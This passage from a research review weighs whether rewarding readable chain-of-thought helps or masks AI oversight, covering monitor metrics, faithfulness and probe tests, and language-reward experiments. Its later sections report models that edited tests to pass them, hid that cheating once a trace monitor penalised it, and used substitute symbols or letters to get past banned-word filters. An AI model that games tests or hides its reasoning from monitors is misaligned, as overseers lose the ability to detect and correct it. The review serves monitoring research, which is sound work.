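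- Process evaluations use problems with few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three ways to solve it with special relativity. If the model gets it right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of this in the trace. A model that gets it wrong may have used the right method and slipped in the arithmetic, so there are no reliable negatives. The researchers set TNR to 1, which means the score is recall alone.
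- Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.

A low g-mean² doesn't show why detection failed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish between information that is missing from the trace and information that is there but in a form the monitor can't read. A test of the two views has to separate these causes, because people who hold the protecting view worry mostly about unreadable information, while those who hold the masking view worry mostly about missing information.

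### Scoring a monitor when the cause is uncertain

Intervention evaluations have a difficulty of their own. If a model gives the hinted answer, nobody can tell from that one run whether it used the hint or would have reached the same answer anyway. MonitorBench, a benchmark for monitorability, therefore scores monitors against the smallest share of successes that the hint could account for, using the same ratio as Bürger and colleagues in their medical study. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the score as follows:

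R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(F / R, 1)

Here p₁ is the success rate with the hint, p₀ the success rate without it, and F the share of successful hinted runs in which the monitor reports that the hint influenced the answer.

Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80%. Out of 100 runs with the hint, 80 succeed, and about 20 would have succeeded without it, so at least 60 of the 80 successes (75%) are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 36 of the 80 (45%), its score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

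R, the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused, can be well below the true share. In an example from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a model without a hint guesses at random among four options. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option in 85% of runs. R is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, but the hint caused 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%, of those choices. A monitor could correctly flag 71% of them and get a perfect score while missing a quarter of the choices the hint caused. The gap disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so open-ended questions work better than multiple choice.

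MonitorBench's score also doesn't penalize false alarms. Bürger and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score by describing every factor in the prompt as influential. OpenAI's version multiplies the score by √(TNR₁ × TNR₀), where TNR₁ is the true negative rate on runs with the hint in which the model chose another answer, and TNR₀ is the true negative rate on runs without the hint. If the score is 0.6, TNR₁ is 0.81 and TNR₀ is 1, the result is 0.54. Bürger and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem, because a hint can influence a model's reasoning even when the model chooses another answer. A monitor that correctly flagged that influence would get a lower score.

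Small samples can also mislead, because researchers can calculate the score only for questions where the hint seems to help. Wang and colleagues ran each test item four times. If a model succeeded half the time with or without the hint, then in four runs with it and four without, the model would still do better with the hint on about 36% of questions by chance. The monitor would then be penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist.

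In their 2026 update, Guan and colleagues use 60% of the runs to check that the effect is clearly positive and the other 40% to calculate the score. This changed their reading of a large training run at OpenAI. Noise had caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in training on a test of deliberate underperformance. That fall could easily have been mistaken for evidence of masking.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

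The masking view also claims that the text no longer reflects the model's computation, and detection scores can't show whether this is true. Most tests of this claim go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks and checked whether its answers changed.

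**Truncating the trace.** The researchers cut the trace after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. *LIFT* (2025) describes a finer version based on the probability of the answer a to the question q, given the steps r₁ to r_n:

s_i = log p(a | q, r₁…r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁…r_{i−1})

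If cutting the trace just before the fourth step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, then s₄ is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, s₄ is 0. The early steps may have settled the answer, so a low value for late steps doesn't mean that the whole trace had no effect on it.

One test is to insert a mistake into one sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have either ignored the mistake or corrected it, and the two are hard to tell apart. The share of these cases that Jia and Mu counted as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on their grader's instructions. They also found that a model trained to reason was less likely to carry an error through to its answer. So if a model carries fewer errors through after readability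 training, it may be checking its reasoning more carefully rather than no longer using it.

**Paraphrasing.** A second model rewords part of the reasoning trace without seeing the question, and the original model continues from the new version. If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. Lanham and colleagues found almost no change, which is evidence against a code in punctuation or word choice, but not against one that survives rewording, such as a code based on the order of ideas. A stronger version of the test is to train a model on paraphrased traces and check whether it performs worse.

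The simplest test compares a model's accuracy with and without a reasoning trace. Lanham and colleagues also tried replacing the trace with rows of dots and found no gain over having no trace. But a trace can affect answers without improving them much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, yet truncating it changed the answer more often than on six of the other seven tasks.

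*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) combines several of these ideas into a standard for showing that a model reasons through its visible text. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and giving the model the same amount of extra computation without the step's content should not have the same effect as the step itself.

On some tasks, removing the trace can't distinguish the two views. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, any transformer's accuracy falls to a limit set by the task, regardless of its training. On tasks that need enough sequential steps, a model that reasons in a private code would therefore do just as badly without its trace as one that reasons in English that states its actual reasoning. The informative tests for these tasks change the trace's meaning but keep its style, or change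 its wording but keep its meaning.

A model can need its trace to reach an answer without needing it for the behaviour that a monitor is looking for, so Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity. At level 0, the model may not need the trace at all. At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the answer. At level 2, it also needs the trace to process the property of interest, such as the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis. At level 3, it must spend several consecutive steps mainly on that property.

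To test for level 2, researchers generated traces from a medical case that didn't mention the patient's sex. At the point in the trace where the answer had settled, they added the patient's sex to the case, kept the existing trace fixed and recalculated the answer. This had only about 7% of the effect of including the patient's sex from the start. The patient's sex therefore influenced the answer mostly through the trace, rather than through a late adjustment, even though the traces almost never mentioned it. This result counts against the protecting view because it shows that a model can need a readable trace to process information that a reader can't see in it.

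### Comparing the trace with internal activity

Another approach compares what the text reveals with what the model's activations reveal at the same moment. Boppana and colleagues compared a monitor, which reads the text, with a probe, which reads the activations. They also stopped the model at many points in each trace and made it answer early. The monitor could report that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, so it had less reason to solve the question itself. When the probe or the early answer reaches the model's final answer well before the monitor does, the trace is leaving something out, and the researchers call such reasoning performative.

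An early prediction can be correct even if the model hasn't yet committed to an answer, because the model may lean towards an answer, check it properly and find that it was right. Boppana and colleagues found some support for genuine checking. In traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisation were less than half as common per step as in other traces.

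Results can also depend on the point in the reasoning trace at which researchers read the activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict a model's decision and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the first three-quarters of the trace, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 achieved from text alone. At the end of the trace, they scored 0.98. A researcher who probed only the end might have concluded that the activations had encoded the stated decision throughout, when the model had just finished writing its reasoning.

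Failure to find something is also only weak evidence that it is absent. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens worked well.

Even a successful probe may have found information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can check this by steering the model, which means changing its activations along the direction the probe found, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often justified the new decision. Jia and Mu could predict from activations how a model would respond to an inserted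 error, but steering mostly failed to change the response.

### A matched experiment

A direct test of the two views would train several copies of one model on the same problems, for the same number of steps and with the same reward for correct answers. Some copies would also receive a readability reward, either a language consistency reward, which scores only form, or a reward from a grader that looks for clear reasoning, which may penalise honest admissions. Each condition needs several copies, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

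Training has to continue until the copies trained without readability pressure produce traces that are hard to follow. If their traces stay readable, the pressure has nothing to protect, and the experiment can test only whether it masks reasoning.

Each problem would have a loophole whose use is obvious from the output, so researchers could identify cheating without relying on the trace. Some loopholes should take written steps to exploit, such as a hidden flaw in an answer checker that the model must work out from a series of examples. Others, such as a leaked answer the model can copy, should take almost none. Researchers could confirm the difference by testing whether the model can exploit each loophole without a trace, perhaps using Bürger and colleagues' threshold of 1%. They should repeat the test after training, since a model may learn to do more without writing.

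The researchers would then take four kinds of measurement.

**Readability.** People and an AI grader would rate the traces without knowing which training produced them.

**Recall at a fixed false alarm rate.** The monitor gives each trace a suspicion score S. For each condition, researchers find the threshold t at which it flags 1% of honest runs, then measure how many cheating runs it catches:

P(S > t | honest) = 0.01

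recall = P(S > t | cheating)

The comparison could mislead if the false-alarm rate isn't fixed. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheating in messy traces but also flags 10% of honest ones, while in readable traces it catches 70% and flags 1%. The g-mean² is 0.72 for the messy traces and 0.69 for the readable ones. The messy traces look slightly easier to monitor, but perhaps only because the monitor flags strange text more often. Setting the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate takes many honest runs. With 1,000 runs, the threshold rests on about ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

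A monitor given only the model's actions would provide a baseline. A second monitor could read the messy traces after a separate model had rewritten them in plain English. If the rewriting improves recall, the information was in the traces but hard to read, unless the rewriting model added reasoning that wasn't in the original.

**Dependence on the trace.** Researchers could truncate the trace, paraphrase it or replace it with rows of dots to see whether the model needs the text and its exact wording. The most relevant test would be to edit the stated plan, for example by changing "I will write a general function" to "I will return the values the tests expect", and let the model continue. If the words have their ordinary meaning for the model, its actions should tend to follow the new plan.

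Researchers would train a probe on each copy's internal activity to predict cheating. They would record its predictions before the reasoning trace begins, at several points during it, and at the end. They would then compare these with the monitor's predictions at the same points, setting both to the same false alarm rate. They would also use steering to check whether what the probe detects affects the model's behaviour.

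The table shows what each view predicts for copies trained with readability pressure, compared with copies trained without it.

| Measure | Protecting view | Masking view |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Higher | Higher |
| Recall when cheating needs written steps | Higher, or at least as high | The same or lower |
| Recall when cheating needs few steps | At least as high | Lower, probably by more |
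| Accuracy on hard tasks after removing the trace | Collapses in both | Collapses in both |
| Actions after editing the stated plan | Follow the new plan as often or more often | Follow the new plan less often |
| Accuracy after paraphrasing | Little change | May fall, if the wording carries a code |
| How far the probe is ahead of the monitor | The same or less | More |

### Why readability alone settles nothing

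Training rewards readable text directly, so both views predict that readability will rise. Suppose someone considers the views equally likely and gives a rise a 95% chance under either one. Observing a rise multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the views remain equally likely.

A large fall in recall would favor the masking view. Suppose, for illustration, that such a fall has a 10% chance under the protecting view and a 60% chance under the masking view. Seeing one would then raise the probability of the masking view from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. By the same calculation, the collapse in accuracy on hard tasks is uninformative because it is about equally likely under both views.

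Unchanged recall would be the hardest result to interpret, because both views allow it. If actions still followed the stated plan and the probe outperformed the monitor by no more than before, the pressure would have done no visible harm, but it wouldn't have helped the monitor either. If actions no longer followed the stated plan, the result would favour the masking view, because the monitor might be relying on clues that a later model could lose.

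The results could also differ by type of cheating. Recall might improve for cheating that needs written steps and fall for cheating that takes almost no thought. Each view would then be right about some behaviours, and whether to use readability pressure would depend on which behaviours a developer most needs to catch. If rewriting the messy traces in plain English raised recall to the level of the readable ones, developers could rewrite traces for the monitor instead of changing the training.

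## Experiments that add or remove pressure on language and readability

DeepSeek ran a small version of the matched experiment by training one model with and without a reward for keeping to a single language. Other researchers have since forced models to reason in one language, removed language rewards, or rewarded models for writing gibberish. Most of them measured accuracy and the appearance of the text, so their results are only indirect evidence about oversight.

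### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, to stop it from mixing languages as R1-Zero had. If the target is English, a 1,000-word reasoning trace containing 50 Chinese words scores 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company added this score directly to the other rewards, for both reasoning problems and general requests.

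How strongly the language reward affects training depends on the other attempts at the same problem, because training divides each score by the spread within the group. Suppose all 16 attempts are right, and half are entirely in English while the other half are 80% English. The language scores are 1.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the attempts get advantages of +1 and −1 based only on language. If only 4 of the 16 are right, the same difference in language changes an attempt's advantage by about 0.45, while getting the answer right changes it by about 2.25. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The problems it always gets right include many easy ones, where the answer depends least on the reasoning text.

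To test the reward, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but held steady with it. Scores on a mathematics benchmark were about the same either way, while scores on a coding benchmark were slightly lower with the reward.

The ablation shows that the reward keeps traces in one language, as we would expect under either view. Mathematics scores stayed level, which also fits both views, since the model may have done the same reasoning in English or its answers may never have depended much on the words. DeepSeek did not measure monitorability, or edit or truncate the traces to test whether the model used them.

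The reward also did not eliminate mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave both models Chinese versions of 500 competition mathematics problems. R1 switched languages at least once on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues think their sampling method, which always picks the most likely token, may explain this. Although R1 switched on more problems, it wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language, 0.38% compared with 0.82%. DeepSeek's reward is based on the number of words in each language, not the number of switches, so a few stray English terms barely lower it.

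### Why models mix languages

Li and colleagues compared related models at different stages of training. Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems after pretraining alone, and its chatbot version did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, switched on 77.4%. These models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the researchers also followed a single small model through its training. It mixed languages more as training went on. Its mixed-language attempts scored better than its single-language attempts at the same problems, so the training algorithm made them more likely.

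Some of the language switches have an obvious use. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the English word "undefined", which is one token. Either Chinese equivalent takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases like "Final Answer". When it was stuck, it sometimes changed language completely, but it usually still didn't solve the problem. With English prompts, it switched languages on only 0.6% of problems.

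*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 15 languages. Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more as problems became harder. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, as we would expect if training constrains the answer but not the reasoning trace.

A model's reasoning language can also change for reasons unrelated to how useful that language is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that learned to behave differently depending on whether it reasoned in English or Chinese. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions then made it reason in Chinese more often on both that set and another. The reward was not based on language, so Chinese presumably spread because it accompanied rewarded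 behaviour.

When researchers remove a language reward from a multilingual model, it usually switches to English. In *Think Natively* (2025), a model trained without the reward became more accurate but responded to every question in English. *LANG* (2026) also reports a pronounced drift into English. This is bad for users who can't read English, but the model is still using a human language rather than a private code, and a monitor that reads English may even find the traces easier to follow.

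### What it costs to reason in one language

Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to one language by blocking all tokens from the other. On the Chinese versions of the competition problems, accuracy fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in-the-blank mathematics from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Switching to English seems to help in general but hurt on problems that probably appeared mostly in Chinese in the training data. When the researchers trained a probe to predict which switches would help and used it to guide the model, accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

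Blocking tokens pushes a model into text it would not otherwise have written, so some of the 5.6-point loss may come from that disruption. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fine-tuning separate copies of a model on traces in English, in Korean, or in English with key terms left in Korean. On a set of difficult mathematics problems in Korean, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 48.1% with English traces, 25.6% with Korean ones and 55.8% with mixed ones. An 8-billion-parameter Korean model scored 60.5%, 31.8% and 57.4%. Reasoning only in Korean roughly halved both models' scores, even after fine-tuning on Korean traces.

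Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a milder intervention in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They started each trace with a sentence, in the user's language, saying that the model would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% on competition mathematics across 11 languages, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier school-level problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on as few as 100 examples also improved the language match, again with some loss of accuracy.

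The effect of a language constraint on accuracy depends heavily on which language it rules out. Wang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and limited the reasoning trace to one script. For puzzles in Hindi, limiting the trace to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% compared with letting the model write freely. For puzzles in English, French or Chinese, limiting the trace to the question's script lowered accuracy slightly or not at all. A developer who rewards English traces for English questions may therefore lose almost no accuracy.

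How a developer applies the pressure also matters. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* compares several training methods on Qwen3-8B in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. One adds Mistral's bonus of 0.1 for a response in the right language. Another gives the bonus to correct responses if at least 10% of their reasoning steps are in the target language, then raises the requirement in stages to 95%. The table gives averages over the five languages.

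| Training reward | Steps in the target language | Accuracy on harder problems | Accuracy on easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 7% | 40% | 81% |
| Correct answers and a fixed language bonus | 98% | 32% | 77% |
| Correct answers and a gradually rising requirement | 98% | 38% | 79% |

The figure for the share of steps comes from the harder problems. The gradual method recovered most of the loss, but it also started from a model fine-tuned on part-translated traces, so the schedule may not account for all of the recovery. In a separate test, the researchers dropped the schedule and gave larger rewards for a higher share of steps in the target language, which is closer to DeepSeek's formula. The model switched language quickly, but its accuracy was lower than with the schedule at every point in training.

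Changing the language of the trace lowered accuracy on hard problems but barely affected it on easy ones. This is evidence that the text matters, since we would expect this pattern if models need written steps for hard problems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a badly written trace might also mislead a model that would have done better without one.

But a penalty can also lead the model to satisfy the reward without changing how it reasons. The multilingual models that learned to fool a language detector did this, but they were also rewarded when a stronger model approved of their reasoning. The plain bonus largely worked as intended when used without that second reward.

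### Written language and internal language

Models that write in one language may still work partly in another. Researchers often study this with the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations at a middle layer and converts them into a word as if that layer were the last:

word at layer l = the token with the highest score in W · norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the activation vector at layer l, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores.

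*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied this method to four ordinary language models. As Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers showed the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French ones appeared. Small grammatical words such as "du" did not go through English. The models varied a good deal. In Mandarin, 71% of the words generated by Gemma 2 27B went through English, compared with 41% for Aya 23, which has more multilingual training.

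The logit lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept shared by all languages might look English just because English dominates the training data. Schut and colleagues therefore also steered the models towards particular topics. Steering directions calculated from English sentences worked better than those from the language the model was writing, which is hard to explain if the internal concepts are neutral between languages. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), however, argues that models also rely on the input language internally, because GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation. Which language a model relies on internally probably varies with the model and the task.

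Wang and colleagues extended this work to reasoning traces. When a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 worked on puzzles in Hindi, Latin script dominated its hidden layers, and Hindi script appeared only near the end. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the trace. For Hindi and Arabic puzzles in three models, the correlations between script use in the hidden layers and in the trace ranged from 0.72 to 0.996. Each correlation rests on at most seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly, so the trace follows the internal script less closely than these figures imply.

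People who hold the masking view worry about decoupling, where the content of a model's written reasoning differs from that of its internal reasoning. A difference in language is not by itself decoupling. If a model settles on "lake" internally and writes "lac", a French reader learns what an English reader would have learned from "lake". An example of decoupling would be a model that wrote "lac" and then carried on as though it had written "forest". Editing steps in a French or Hindi trace could test for this, but the logit lens can't.

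Translation can still lose information. If a model fails to write down an intermediate result in Hindi, it may not have that result to use later. This could be why forcing models to reason in a language they know less well lowers their accuracy.

### Rewarding drift and illegibility

Some researchers have reversed the pressure towards readable language to see whether models develop reasoning that works but that people can't read. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the research mentoring programme SPAR, describes using mathematics problems to train small models distilled from R1. The rewards either allowed the models' reasoning to drift away from readable language or encouraged it to.

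One method was to raise the sampling temperature T, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If one token is 99 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is only about 21 times as likely at T = 1.5, so the rarer token's share rises from 1% to about 4.5%. With T = 1.5 and a small bonus for unpredictable text, several models wrote more and more nonsense during training while their accuracy held steady or improved.

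The nonsense appeared between ordinary steps. In one problem, a customer wants an $800 phone, can trade in an old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. The trace was full of code fragments and characters from several scripts, but it also contained the readable steps $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7.

The SPAR researchers also rewarded models for drifting from a reference model, which training usually penalizes. Many of the models finished their reasoning normally, then added long strings of repeated symbols, an easy way to earn the reward without affecting the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible despite the reward.

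The researchers judged from the transcripts that the gibberish did not help the model reason, but they did not test this by removing it. They suggest training one copy of a model on the original traces and another on cleaned ones, then comparing the two. A commenter on the post expects models to learn to make some use of the gibberish with longer training, since it is already there. That seems plausible, and a model would gain little from using it on school-level arithmetic.

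*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a more direct attempt, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that a judge model rated as illegible. The model fooled a weak judge by putting a long stretch of gibberish before a normal solution. With a stronger judge, which rated only the lines that looked most like mathematics, the model never produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens.

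The reward may have made that failure more likely. In the run with the stronger judge, it was

(0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)) × format

where correctness and format are each 0 or 1. A wrong answer with an illegibility of 0.6 earns 1.1, while a right answer with an illegibility of 0.1 earns only 0.7. The model could do well by writing useless nonsense, and it did. Another run paid nothing for wrong answers, but used the weak judge. That model wrote normal mathematics and repeated the last line many times.

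This result resembles that of the multilingual models that fooled the language detector. In both cases the model changed the text in whatever way most easily satisfied the judge, as the masking view predicts. But the reasoning stayed in the text, where a careful reader could find it, which is closer to what the protecting view predicts. Larger models with more training might hide it better, and some production models have developed odd vocabulary of their own.

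### Legibility and monitorability under ordinary training

The conflict between correctness and legibility predates today's reasoning models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school-level mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder to check. They then trained a small "verifier" to judge solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that would fool it. People working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training a model to convince a reader can help or harm oversight, depending on whether the reward also requires the solution to be right.

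More recently, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* measured the same conflict and found that training for correct answers alone lowered legibility scores by 2.1 points.

Yet monitorability can improve without a reward for readability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They put hints in test questions and used g-mean² to score how well a monitor could tell from the trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. The table shows the average gains for both models. The early figure is the best improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late figure is any further gain over that peak by step 800.

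| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figure comes from the best checkpoint, so noise alone would make it somewhat positive. The differences between types of data are more informative. Science training made one model harder to monitor on science and coding questions. Training on instruction-following data after the other types raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other, although those runs also lasted longer.

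More monitorable models didn't appear to rely more on their traces. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the models' responses became more predictable and as they paid more attention to the prompt, but tended to fall as the answer paid more attention to the reasoning. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that attended to it more closely might mention them more often without depending more on its trace. As a check, the researchers changed the conclusion of a draft trace and looked at whether the answer changed with it. This measure rose and fell with monitorability on most tasks for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

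Both models were also harder to monitor on harder questions. This may be because a model that can't solve a question can take the hinted answer, which requires very little reasoning. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning.

A developer who tests a readability reward only by comparing the model before and after training might credit the reward with gains that ordinary training would have produced anyway.

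### What nobody measured

None of these studies of language rewards tested whether a monitor caught more misbehaviour with the reward than without it. Researchers could have tested this with DeepSeek's pair of 7-billion-parameter models by giving both the same hinted questions and comparing the monitor's scores, with and without translating the mixed-language traces into English.

The studies also didn't compare how much a model depended on its trace before and after language training. The drops in accuracy suggest that models use the text, but don't establish whether a reward strengthens or weakens that use. Wang and colleagues compared internal and written scripts in finished models, so it is also unclear whether a language reward changes the internal processing or only the last few layers that produce the words.

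Most of the tasks were mathematics, logic puzzles and exam questions, on which the models had little to conceal. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to measuring oversight because they asked whether people could spot wrong solutions, but that is different from spotting a model that cheats to get an answer that passes every check.

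## Experiments that penalise what the reasoning says

Researchers at OpenAI trained a coding model that cheated on its tests, and penalised it when its reasoning revealed the cheating. Unlike this model, most of those in the language experiments had nothing to conceal.

### Penalising traces that mention cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, began with a real training run in which one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time was learning to write code and was rewarded for passing every test. The model found two ways to avoid the tests, and both worked on nearly every task. A monitor based on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers could check the monitor's results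 because both cheats left simple patterns in the code.

A monitor this good is an appealing training signal. To see what training against a monitor would do, the researchers trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, where it was able to edit the tests but was instructed not to. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. They rewarded one version of the model for passing the tests and the other for passing them without triggering a monitor that read only its trace.

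Without the penalty, the model cheated increasingly often, and the monitor's recall rose to nearly 100% because the model stated its plan openly in the traces. With the penalty, the model cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. In a typical trace, the model considered a few sensible fixes and some files to check, then simply changed a test so that it would pass.

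A rough calculation suggests why. If the monitor catches a cheat with probability q, cheating earns the reward with probability 1 − q. Ignoring false alarms, an honest attempt earns it with probability p, the model's chance of solving the task. Cheating pays better when

1 − q > p

If q is 0.95, honest work earns more reward on average than cheating on any task the model can solve more than 5% of the time. Once the traces have changed enough to bring q close to 0, cheating earns more on every task the model can't solve reliably. This fits the order of events in training, where the penalised model at first produced more genuine solutions than the other model and cheated no more often, and the concealment came later.

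A developer with no independent measure of cheating could easily misread such a result. Suppose cheating falls from 40% of runs to 25%, while the monitor's recall falls from 95% to 2%. The monitor then flags 0.5% of runs, down from 38%, and the problem seems nearly solved.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only to filter finished work, not in training. The model attempted each task up to 32 times, and the researchers took the first attempt the monitor accepted. Few accepted solutions from the model trained without the penalty were cheats, although midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts. For the penalised model, accepted cheats became much more common from about a quarter of the way through training.

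This is the strongest evidence for the masking view so far, but the conditions made concealment easy. Editing a test takes little reasoning, so the model could cheat without writing its plan in the trace. The monitor also couldn't see the actions, where the cheating was obvious. Baker and colleagues think that more complex cheats may be much harder to carry out without writing about them, at least for current models.

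### Banning words that the task needs

The penalised model might have stopped using its trace to plan the cheating, or the trace might still have contributed in a way the monitor didn't recognise. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, separated these possibilities by penalising words that the model needed to solve the problem. In two of their three tasks, the penalty for using n banned strings was

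penalty = 1 − e^(−k·n)

With k at 0.075, cutting the number of banned strings from 20 to 19 reduces the penalty by 0.017, while going from 1 to 0 reduces it by 0.072. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, so training encouraged the model to remove the last few banned strings but not to sacrifice a correct answer to do so.

In the first task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model multiplied numbers without the usual multiplication sign by switching to a word. When the researchers banned the obvious words, it switched to another symbol. After they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a lookalike character that wasn't on the list.

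The second task was to track a coin through a series of flips without naming either side. In the successful run, the model used two arbitrary letters instead and got 98% of the answers right. When the researchers started every trace with the same letter, accuracy fell to about 55%. A model that always relied on that letter would score about 50%, because the letter is right about half the time. Accuracy stayed at 98% when the trace started in the same format but without a letter, so the model was using the letters to track the coin.

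In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and was penalised for writing their names. It used nicknames, initials and generic nouns instead, even for names that had never appeared in training. Accuracy dipped when the names nearly disappeared and recovered as the substitutes spread, which suggests that the substitutes helped. But the researchers ran the forced-letter test only on the coin task, and some of the published story traces look more like confusion than code, including one that raises the possibility that "Mixology", a topic in the story, is somebody's name.

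Even with a training setup designed to encourage exploration, only one of the three final coin runs found a working substitution. The model learned faster when the prompt suggested one. In an early version of the story task, an instruction to give the final answer in lower case led the model to write the names in lower case too, which got past the filter. The researchers removed that instruction.

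All three tasks used a filter that looked for exact strings. Skaf and colleagues call the traces steganographic because they contain useful reasoning that the monitor can't detect. But a person would understand a synonym or a nickname at once. The experiments show that a model can evade a crude filter by rewording reasoning it needs. They are much weaker evidence that it could hide the same reasoning from a reader who understands the language.

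### What carries over to readability training

In both experiments, training changed the text while much of the behaviour or computation behind it stayed the same. A reward for readability could have the same effect. In the story task, the change also extended beyond the words that training penalised. Skaf and colleagues worry that even a trivial ban, such as one on profanity, might teach a model to conceal more serious things, though they didn't test this.

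The incentive to conceal applies less readily to language bonuses. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model lost its whole reward if it gave an honest account of cheating. A language bonus like Mistral's is much smaller, and the model still receives it for an honest account in the right language.

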